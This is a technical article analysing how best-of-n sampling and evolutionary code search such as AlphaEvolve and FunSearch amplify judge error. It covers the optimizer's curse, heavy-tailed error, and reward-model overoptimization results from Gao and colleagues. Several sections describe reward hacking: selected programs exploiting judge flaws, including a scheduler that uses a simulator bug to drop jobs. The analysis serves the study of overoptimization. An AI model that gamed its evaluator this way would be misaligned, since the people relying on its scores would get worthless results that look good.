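# How selection intensity amplifies judge error in best-of-n and evolutionary search

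## Judges, best-of-n, evolutionary archives and selection intensity

Search by selection means producing many candidate solutions to a problem, scoring each one automatically and keeping those with the highest scores. Engineers combine it with language models to write software, look for mathematical objects and pick the best of several answers to a question. The judge is whatever does the scoring, such as a test suite, a simulator, another language model or a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which answers a human would prefer). Judges make mistakes, so keeping the highest scores favours candidates that the judge overrates as well as good ones, and the balance between the two can shift as the search examines more candidates.

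A data centre holds thousands of machines, each with some free processor time and memory, and every incoming job needs some of both. When a machine runs out of memory while half its processors sit idle, no further job fits and those processors are wasted. Engineers call such leftovers stranded resources, and a better scheduler leaves fewer of them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a better scheduler at Google. The search rewrote one short function that takes a job's needs and a machine's free capacity and returns a priority. The job then goes to the machine with the highest priority. The judge was a simulator running on historical snapshots of the company's workloads.

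Suppose a team can generate and score up to 1,000 candidate schedulers. One option is best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000. The team sends a language model the same starting program and instructions 1,000 times, so no candidate influences any other. It then scores each result once in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest score.

The alternative is an evolutionary archive, run here for 10 generations of 100 programs each. The model writes 100 variants of the starting program, the simulator scores them, and the model edits the better ones to make the next generation. Both runs used 1,000 generated programs and 1,000 scorings. The best-of-n winner is one edit away from the starting program, while the archive's winner may be ten edits away, nine of them made to programs that had already scored well.

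Novikov and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They tested their full system against a version that gave the model the same initial program every time. For the same computing budget, the full system scored higher on two mathematical tasks, multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications and fitting more spheres of equal size around a central one. Anyone can check those scores by counting, so a higher score is a real gain, which is not guaranteed with a data-centre simulator.

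### One cycle of an archive

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, define an evolutionary coding agent by its parts: a task with an executable judge, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that write changes, and a procedure that selects which programs feed later generations. AlphaEvolve's main loop fits in six lines of pseudocode. For the scheduler it runs like this:

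1. Draw a parent from the archive, plus a few other stored schedulers as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from their code, their scores and the instructions for the task.
3. Ask the language model for an edit, in the form of old lines and the new lines that replace them.
4. Apply the edit to the parent, which gives a child program.
5. Run the child in the simulator to get its score.
6. Store the child and its score in the archive, where it can become a parent in turn, and go back to the start.

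*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves a single function and used about a million model samples. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files and needs only thousands of samples. OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, and its announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025), gives example settings of 1,000 iterations and a population of 500 programs.

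Most of the selection happens when the algorithm picks a parent from the archive. In tournament selection, as *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes it, the algorithm draws t stored candidates at random and the best of them becomes a parent. This is a small best-of-n inside the archive, and a larger t means stronger selection. FunSearch uses a softer rule. It groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, then draws a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's overall score and T is a setting called the temperature. A group that scores T higher than another is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to supply the parent, whether its lead comes from better programs or from the judge's mistakes.

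Selection also enters at less obvious places. FunSearch splits its archive into separate populations, or islands, and every four hours it discards the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each from the top program of a surviving island. AlphaEvolve, on the account in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), returns only top-ranked correct programs to the archive at all. And people repeat whole searches. On the hardest problem that Romera-Paredes and colleagues report, 4 of 140 runs found the record-size solution, so the published result is in effect the best of 140 searches. (That score was an exact count too, so the extra selection did no harm.)

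All of this depends on the judge, which the people who run the search usually have to build themselves. When customers rent AlphaEvolve as a service, Google supplies the language models, the program database and the code that writes prompts, and the customer designs and implements the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

### Judge error, fresh and inherited

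True quality is what the searcher wants. For the scheduler, it might be the share of the data centre's capacity it would recover in real use over the next year. Judge error is a candidate's judge score minus its true quality, with both measured on the same scale. If a scheduler recovers 3.6% of capacity in the simulator and would recover 2.9% in the real data centre, its judge error is +0.7 percentage points.

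Nobody can observe next year's recovery while the search is running. Experimenters therefore use a proxy score, which the search optimizes, and a gold score, a better measure that stands in for true quality. In Google's case, the simulator gave the proxy score and a test set of recent workloads not used in the search gave a gold score. After deployment, the engineers could also measure the machines themselves. Novikov and colleagues report that these measurements confirmed the simulator's results, with an average recovery of 0.7% of the company's fleet-wide computing resources. The set-up probably helped. The evolved function could only rank machines that Google's cluster manager had already found able to run the job, so no candidate could raise its score by placing a job where it did not fit.

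The proxy score can also rise while the gold score falls. Programming contests on the Japanese site AtCoder have public and private tests, and Pelleriti and colleagues used the private tests to rescore programs that had evolved against the public score. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

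A candidate's descendants can inherit some judge errors but not others. Suppose a tired teacher's marks vary randomly by a few points, even when she marks the same essay twice, and she also gives every long essay five points more than it deserves. She hands out the ten top-scoring essays as models for the next assignment. Pupils who imitate a long essay write long essays and get the extra five points again, but pupils who imitate an essay that got a lucky mark gain nothing from that luck, because the random error is different for each new essay.

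A human judge's tiredness produces fresh noise, which is error that varies each time she scores a candidate. If she also favors longer candidates, that bias produces inherited error, which comes from features that a candidate's descendants can keep. A scheduling simulator can have both kinds of error. If it generates random job arrivals for every run, fresh noise arises because some schedulers get easier workloads than others. If it leaves out the time a machine needs to load a new job's data, it overrates schedulers that scatter jobs widely, and a child program that keeps its parent's scattering code is overrated too.

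In principle, averaging many scores of the same candidate separates fresh noise from inherited error, because the noise cancels and the inherited error stays. If a simulator replays one fixed set of historical days and a scheduler happens to suit those days, the resulting error is inherited, though it is easy to mistake for luck. A second run gives the same score, and children that share the relevant code will suit the same days.

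Random and persistent judge errors of the same size inflate the winner's score equally in a single round of best-of-n, and the winner has no descendants, so the distinction between them hardly matters. It matters a great deal in an evolutionary archive, because inherited error can accumulate over generations.

### Selection intensity

Comparing a best-of-1,000 run with a best-of-10 run, or with one generation of an archive, takes a measure of how hard each one selects. Bashir (2011), in *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization*, gives the standard one. Subtract the mean score of all candidates from the mean score of the selected ones; the result is the selection differential. Divide it by the standard deviation σ of all the scores, and the result is the selection intensity:

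$$I = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{selected}} - \bar{s}_{\text{all}}}{\sigma}$$

The division removes the units, which animal breeders wanted so that they could compare selecting cows for litres of milk with selecting hens for number of eggs. In the 1990s, researchers began using the idea to predict the speed of genetic algorithms, which are computer searches that imitate breeding. In *Let's Get Ready to Rumble* (2004), Sastry and Goldberg trace this use to a 1993 paper by Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen on the breeder genetic algorithm. In the model Sastry and Goldberg use, the number of generations until the population converges is proportional to 1/I, so doubling the intensity halves the time.

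Best-of-n keeps a single candidate, so its expected selection intensity is the average of the highest of n scores, measured in standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it depends only on n. For n = 2 it is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.56, the value Sastry and Goldberg use for tournaments between two candidates. The last column below applies these intensities to the scheduler. It assumes, for illustration, that candidates recover 2.0% of capacity on average in the simulator, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

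| Candidates n | Expected maximum of n standard normal draws | √(2 ln n) | Winner's expected simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.28% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.77% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.25% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.62% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 3.93% |

This growth is slow. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.61.

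The highest of n draws from a bell curve rises slowly with n because the curve's tail is thin. The chance that one draw lands above a height x shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2), so among n draws the average number above x is roughly n·exp(−x²/2). The highest draw tends to be near the height where that number equals one, which is x = √(2 ln n). Reaching a height x therefore takes about exp(x²/2) draws.

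The formula overshoots somewhat, as the table shows, because the rough version of the tail leaves out a factor of about 1/(x√(2π)). But it is also a strict ceiling, and the proof is short. Write M for the maximum. For any positive number t, exp(tM) is at most the sum of exp(tX) over all n draws X, and each term in that sum has mean exp(t²/2). Since exp(t·E[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)], it is at most n·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

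$$E[M] \le \frac{\ln n}{t} + \frac{t}{2}$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). Nothing in the argument requires the draws to be independent, so the ceiling also holds for candidates that resemble one another.

Real scores are often not normally distributed. Many generated programs crash, which puts a cluster of failures at the bottom of the distribution, and a test suite has a highest possible score. If the upper tail is fatter than a normal distribution's because a few candidates score extremely well, the maximum can grow much faster than the table suggests.

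In an archive, each generation has its own selection intensity. If the 10 best of 100 schedulers become parents, the intensity is about 1.73, well below the 3.24 of best-of-1,000, but the archive selects again in the next generation from those parents' descendants. The scheme of 10 generations is a simplification. Bashir points out that selection intensity requires a clear set of parents in each generation, and both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run asynchronously, adding new programs to the archive whenever they are ready. For such systems, tournament size or temperature is a more practical measure of how strongly the search selects.

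Selection intensity measures how far selection raises the judge's scores, which contain error. In the example, the best of 1,000 schedulers has an expected simulator score of 3.62%, against 2.0% for an average candidate, but the data centre benefits only from the part of that 1.62-point difference that is true quality. When selection gets stronger, because the team generates 10,000 candidates or runs the archive for another 10 generations, how much of the additional gain is true quality rather than error?

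## How one round of best-of-n selects for judge error

A candidate's judge score is its true quality plus its judge error, s = q + e. In the simplest model, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the error has mean zero. The variance of the score is then the sum of the variances of quality and error, σ_s² = σ_q² + σ_e².

Among candidates that share a score s, the average true quality lies on a straight line:

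$$E[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_s^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

Here μ is the mean of all candidates. The slope is the ordinary regression slope, which is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. That covariance is just σ_q², because the error is independent of quality. Best-of-n uses nothing except the scores, so the line applies to its winner too. The winner's expected score is i·σ_s above the mean, where i is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Putting that into the line splits the winner's lead into two parts:

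$$\text{expected quality gain} = i\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \text{expected error} = i\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_s}$$

If true quality and judge error both have variance 1, the winner of 10 candidates has, on average, a quality gain of 1.54/√2 = 1.09 and a judge error of the same size. With 1,000 candidates, both averages rise to 2.29, so error still makes up half of the winner's average lead in score over the average candidate. In this model, the winner's average true quality never falls as n grows.

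Suppose that half the variance in the schedulers' simulator scores is error. Then half of each gain in expected score from adding candidates is real. The best of 1,000 candidates has an expected simulator score of 3.62% and would recover 2.81% in the data centre. With 10,000 candidates, the simulator score rises to 3.93% and the real recovery to 2.96%.

With a worse judge, whose error variance is four times the quality variance, only a fifth of each gain is real. Averaging repeated scores can be a better use of the simulator than scoring more candidates. Suppose all the scheduler's error is independent on each run and the team has 1,000 simulator runs. Scoring 1,000 candidates once gives an expected real gain of 0.81 percentage points, while scoring 250 candidates four times each gives 0.89.

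If quality and error have covariance c, the slope of the line becomes (σ_q² + c)/σ_s². When c is below −σ_q², the slope is negative and each additional candidate lowers the winner's expected quality. But the line stays straight as long as quality and score are jointly normal, so in this model the winner's expected quality cannot first rise with n and then fall.

### The optimizer's curse

A manager who budgets for the simulator's estimate of 3.62% will fall short by 0.81 points on average, even though the simulator's error averages zero over all candidates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several alternatives and choose the one with the highest estimate. In one example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest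 of the three estimates is, on average, 0.85 too high.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the true values lie further apart, because the best alternative then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation mistake that had made their original paper overstate this effect. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

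Their remedy is to start with a prior distribution for the true values, update it with each estimate using Bayes' rule, and rank the alternatives by their posterior means. In the normal model the posterior mean is the straight line above, so the correction pulls each score towards the average. A simulator score of 3.62% becomes 2.0 + ½ × 1.62 = 2.81%. There is no extra penalty for having picked the best of 1,000, because the line already gives the average quality of candidates with that score, whether they came first among ten or among a thousand. A large n matters because it makes high scores more common.

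Shrinkage often makes the winner's score more accurate without changing which program wins. If every candidate has the same prior and the same error variance, all scores move towards the same mean by the same proportion, so their order does not change.

Shrinking scores toward the prior mean can change which candidate is chosen when the judge measures some candidates more precisely than others. Suppose the prior mean is 2%, scheduler A scores 3.6% in a single simulator run, and scheduler B averages 3.3% over four runs, with independent error in each run. A's lead over the prior mean shrinks by half, which leaves an estimate of 2.80%. B's average has a quarter of the error variance, so B keeps four fifths of its lead and is the better choice at 3.04%. Different priors can have a similar effect, for example if one family of schedulers has a much worse record than another.

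In practice, a team has to estimate the variances. If it relies on repeat runs, which measure only the fresh noise, it will shrink too little. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction also depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate value for the winner or the least regret about the choice.

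### Heavy-tailed error

The even split between quality and error depends on the normal distribution's thin tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with a different kind of error, extreme scores carry almost no information about quality. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

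They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Their theorem about extreme scores assumes that error and quality are independent and that quality has a finite mean. It also needs two conditions on the tails:

- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. For two independent errors, the chance that their sum exceeds a large x is about twice the chance that one of them does, so a huge sum almost always comes from a single huge error.
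- The tail of quality is sufficiently lighter than the tail of error. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p·P(q > t)/P(e > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[q \mid q+e \ge t] = E[q]$$

so candidates with scores above a very high threshold are on average no better than a random candidate. The theorem carries over to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner has the same distribution as a random candidate that happened to beat that score, and the runner-up's score climbs without limit as n grows.

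Suppose quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. A candidate could score 10 with a quality and an error both above 5, which happens about twice in a billion draws, or with ordinary quality and an error of about 10, which happens about once in a thousand. Nearly every candidate with that score therefore has it because of error alone. If errors are instead normal with standard deviation 1, a quality and an error both above 5 are billions of times more likely than a single error of 10. The average quality at a score of 10 is then 5, compared with about 0.4 under the heavy-tailed error. At a score of 40, the average is 20 with normal errors and 0.1 with heavy-tailed ones.

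Light-tailed errors give the opposite guarantee. Kwa and colleagues assume that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, goes to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition. Under it, the expected quality of high scorers grows without limit if quality is independent of error and has no upper limit. An exponential tail falls in between. The chance of an error above t falls by the same factor with each unit increase in t, so beyond some point a higher score gives no more information about quality, and the winner's quality levels off. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds the same range of outcomes when true quality is bounded and independent of error. Depending on the error's tail, best-of-n keeps improving, levels off, or returns to the average quality of an unselected candidate.

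Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed errors by scoring 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random sequences. This is only mild evidence against heavy-tailed errors, because the test inferred the errors from the scores. That inference assumes that error is independent of true quality, which they acknowledge seems to fail in practice. The sample of 16,000 texts could also easily miss rare errors. If one text in 100,000 fooled the judge completely, a sample of that size would have an 85% chance of containing none.

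### Rare exploits

Suppose the simulator has a bug that lets a scheduler quietly drop jobs that fit badly. A program that uses the bug scores higher than any honest scheduler, and in a real data centre it would be worth nothing. The language model writes such an exploit once in 1,000 draws. The chance that best-of-n meets at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

which is 1% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 1,000. Whenever an exploit is in the pool, it wins.

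For the other candidates, we still assume that half the variance of the scores is error. In the last column, an exploit counts as zero recovery.

| Candidates n | Chance of meeting an exploit | Expected real recovery if there is none | Expected real recovery overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.38% | 2.36% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.63% | 2.38% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.81% | 1.03% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.96% | about 0% |

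The overall figure peaks at about 2.44%, near n = 40, while the simulator score keeps rising. This overoptimization occurs without any change in how the simulator scores the other 999 candidates in 1,000. Testing the simulator on a few dozen schedulers would probably not reveal the problem.

Shrinkage can change the choice here too. An honest scheduler with a simulator score of 10% would be 16 standard deviations above the mean, so a Bayesian who allowed for bugs would conclude that a program with that score is almost certainly an exploit and choose the program with the next-highest score. This works only when exploits score too high to be plausible as honest schedulers, because one that scores 3.7%, just above the honest winner, looks like a good scheduler.

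Overoptimization can also happen with no dramatic outliers, if bad candidates have more variable scores than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models correct and incorrect answers as two groups with normally distributed scores. Correct answers have the higher mean μ_c but the smaller standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. At first best-of-n benefits from the higher mean. With enough draws the wider spread wins, because the highest score in each group is roughly its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). The two are equal at

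$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

This gives the rough number of candidates at which the turn happens, not the exact best n. The estimate is extremely sensitive to the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, a difference of 0.5 between the standard deviations puts the crossover at about 7 candidates, and a difference of 0.25 puts it at about 3,000.

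### When best-of-n must eventually get worse

All these cases fit into one picture if candidates are sorted by judge score. Let u be a candidate's percentile in that ranking, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true quality at that percentile. The winner of n draws has a percentile with density n·u^(n−1), which crowds towards 1 as n grows. Its expected true quality is therefore

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

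and for very large n it approaches r(1), the quality at the very top of the ranking. With normal independent error, r rises all the way. With the heavy-tailed error it rises and then sinks back to the average, and with the scheduler bug it drops to zero in the top thousandth.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use this picture to prove when best-of-n gets worse. They assume that true quality is bounded and changes smoothly near both ends of the ranking. If r slopes up at the bottom and down at the top, the winner's expected quality rises with n, peaks and then falls. If r slopes up at both ends, they conclude that quality keeps improving. If r slopes down at both ends, quality falls from the start. If r slopes down at the bottom and up at the top, quality falls and then recovers.

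Take r(u) = u − u⁹⁹ as an example. Quality follows the ranking up to about the 95th percentile and then collapses to zero at the top. The integral works out to

$$f(n) = \frac{98\,n}{(n+1)(n+99)}$$

The judge's ranking is wrong only in the top few percent. A single draw has an expected quality of 0.49. Best-of-10 raises this to 0.82, but best-of-100 brings it back to 0.49, and best-of-1,000 lowers it to 0.09.

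The paper calls this pattern inevitable, but its conditions don't guarantee it, because a judge whose top-ranked candidates really are the best causes no decline. Khalaf and colleagues also state that f has at most one turning point for any bounded true quality, which is too strong. Suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. Then f rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 near n = 45 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. f does have at most one turning point if r rises and then falls only once, and it eventually declines whenever r slopes downward at the top.

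One reason to expect such a slope from a learned judge is that, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes, a large n brings in atypical responses, and a reward model trained on few examples like them scores them less reliably.

### Coverage and average accuracy

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether a judge can be accurate enough on average to make a large n safe. It gives bounds that hold for any judge with a given average accuracy, measured by ε², the mean squared judge error over the language model's own answers.

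The other quantity in their analysis is coverage, which describes how often the language model already produces good answers. It is measured by the coverage coefficient C, which is better when lower and compares the model with an ideal sampler that returns only good answers. C is the ratio of the sampler's probability for an answer to the model's probability for that answer, averaged over the sampler's answers. If 1% of the model's answers are correct, and the ideal sampler draws from those in the same proportions, every ratio is 100, so C is 100.

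Once n is at least a constant times C·ln(R/ε), where R is the top of the quality scale, the winner falls short of the ideal sampler by at most about

$$R\cdot\frac{C\,\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constant factors. The first term shrinks as n grows, because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, and the reason is simple. An answer is at most n times as likely to win as it is to come up in a single draw. The winner's mean squared error is therefore at most n·ε², which makes its typical error at most √n·ε.

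That bound is a worst case, and often very pessimistic. For n = 1,000 and an error standard deviation of 1, it allows a typical error of about 32, while the winner in the normal model had an expected error of 2.29. Huang and colleagues also prove that some problems really are this bad, up to logarithmic factors. Rare exploits show how that is possible, and why average accuracy is the wrong thing to measure if the search will go far into the tail. On a scale from 0 to 1, a worthless answer that gets full marks once in 1,000 draws adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error, but best-of-1,000 draws at least one such answer 63% of the time.

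Even with the best possible n, best-of-n can do worse than the best algorithm. Its guaranteed shortfall scales as ε^(2/3) instead of ε, which for ε = 0.01 is about 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. The gap nearly closes under uniform coverage, a stricter condition that limits the largest of the ratios instead of their average. In the example with 1% correct answers, all the ratios are equal, so a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

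Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism. It is more likely to accept a draw the further the draw's score exceeds a cutoff, and a setting β controls how cautious it is. For a fixed β, more draws cannot push its performance below a guaranteed floor. The researchers compared the method with best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest judge, a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's unselected answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. A judge of 7 billion parameters was good enough that selecting from thousands of answers did no visible harm. With that judge, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

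### Soft best-of-n and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, also draws n candidates and scores them once. Instead of always keeping the highest, it picks candidate j with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^n e^{\lambda s_k}}$$

This notation follows Khalaf and colleagues. At λ = 0 all n candidates are equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the original paper, λ has the opposite effect. FunSearch draws groups of parent programs by the same kind of rule, with 1/T in place of λ. For three schedulers that score 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.6%, λ = 5 gives selection probabilities of about 4%, 11% and 84%.

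With exponential weighting of raw scores, an exploit with an enormous score is almost certain to be chosen. HedgeTune, the tuning method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, first converts judge scores to percentiles, so the top candidate is at most e^λ times as likely to be chosen as the bottom one. With 1,000 candidates, one exploit among them and λ = 5, the exploit is chosen about 0.5% of the time. However, selection is also weak at this setting. The chosen candidate's average percentile is about 81, roughly the same as with best-of-4.

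HedgeTune sets λ from a calibration set of candidates that have both a proxy score and a gold score, perhaps from a better judge that is too expensive to use in every search. At a given λ, it checks whether a higher percentile still goes with a higher gold score among the candidates that soft best-of-n tends to pick. If so, stronger selection would help and λ should go up. If a higher percentile goes with a lower gold score, λ is too high. The best setting is where the two are uncorrelated:

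$$\operatorname{Cov}_{\lambda}\big(r(u),\,u\big) = 0$$

The covariance equals the rate at which expected true quality changes with λ, so a standard root-finding routine can find the λ at which it is zero. For ordinary best-of-n, n can be chosen the same way, by finding where the derivative of f(n) is zero. In the example with r(u) = u − u⁹⁹, the root is √99 ≈ 9.95, which HedgeTune would round to 10.

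Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after reversing the relation between proxy and gold scores at the top of the ranking. When they reversed only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher expected true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. They also trained small reward models to imitate the preferences of a larger one, which supplied the gold scores. Tuning found settings near the peak gold score in cases where overoptimization appeared. If the proxy disagreed with the gold score throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which makes no use of the judge's scores.

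HedgeTune is only as reliable as the gold scores of the top-ranked candidates. If exploits turn up once in 1,000 draws, a calibration set of 500 candidates contains none 61% of the time, and HedgeTune will then set the selection strength higher than is safe. If f has several turning points, the root it finds could be at a local minimum. Capping n is simpler and needs the same kind of data. In *Whether or Where?*, caps chosen from labelled candidate pools did about as well on held-out data as a rank-based soft best-of-n.

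## Reward models tested with up to 60,000 samples

Finding the n at which selection stops helping requires gold scores for a very large number of candidates, and human raters are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. Given two answers to the same prompt, this gold model labels the one it scores higher as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labelled pairs and used the proxies as judges.

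GPT-3 language models generated the answers, and most experiments used a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Unselected answers score zero on average, and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

One pool of answers per prompt is enough to estimate the whole curve. Sort N answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The answer in position i wins a random subset of n answers if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The probability of that is

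$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

and the average of the gold scores with these weights estimates the gold score of best-of-n without bias. The estimate gets noisier as n approaches N, because a handful of top answers then carry nearly all the weight.

The published curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can be much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado. Its proxy score was far higher than the sponge's (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than that of the correct answer, "A sponge", which shows that the gold model makes mistakes too.

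### Measuring selection in nats

Gao and colleagues plot their scores against KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers. Each answer has a ratio, which is the probability that the search returns it divided by the probability that the language model writes it in a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the search returns. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats it as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. If someone draws answers until one lands in the top 1%, the search is 100 times as likely to return each answer in the top 1% as a single draw is, so the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

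For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the rank of the winner. As before, let u be an answer's percentile in the judge's ranking. It has density 1 for a single draw and n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the winner of n draws. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\,E[\ln u]$$

For the winner, the chance that −ln u exceeds x is the chance that u is below e⁻ˣ, which is e⁻ⁿˣ. That is an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so E[ln u] = −1/n and

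$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For large n this is close to ln n − 1. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats and best-of-60,000 has 10.0.

The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same answer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a language model can give just two answers, each with probability ½, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore accurate for long texts, which rarely repeat, but can be far off for one-word answers. The error doesn't change how gold scores depend on n, because the formula only converts n to divergence on the horizontal axis.

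### The best-of-n law and its peak

Gao and colleagues found a simple law once they used the square root of the divergence, d = √KL. It is a natural scale, because the highest of n normal scores grows roughly like √(2 ln n), so the winner's proxy score should be nearly proportional to d. For the gold score they fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α is the rate at which the gold score first rises and β determines how quickly the gains shrink. The slope of R is α − 2βd. It is zero at

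$$d^\star = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

and there the gold score reaches its maximum of α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.)

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Solving ln n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n ≈ 1,400.

| Candidates n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
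| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the first hundred candidates, and going far past the peak lowers the gold score only slightly. The gold score falls back to zero at d = α/β = 5, which would take about 200 billion candidates. A rare exploit of the kind described earlier can do much more damage at n = 10,000.

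The best n is very sensitive to the coefficients because it grows exponentially with the square of α/β. With β = 0.25 the peak is at about 150 candidates, and with β = 0.15 it is at about 180,000. A team that estimates β from a small experiment will know the peak's height much more accurately than its location.

The researchers chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula had predicted the gold scores well, which is stronger evidence for the law than a good fit to existing data. They had no such success with the proxy scores, for which a straight line in d looked about right but did not fit well.

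### Larger judges, more data and larger language models

With the training data and language model held constant, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. A team can use this pattern to predict the peak for a judge it has not yet trained.

More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though α and β followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 pairs four times instead of once only lowered the loss from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different pairs gave a loss of 0.655.

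Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same proxy. The larger one wrote better answers from the start and gained less from selection, but both reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold score. The larger model therefore did not seem to find the judge's flaws sooner, though the researchers acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

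### Reinforcement learning and the limits of KL

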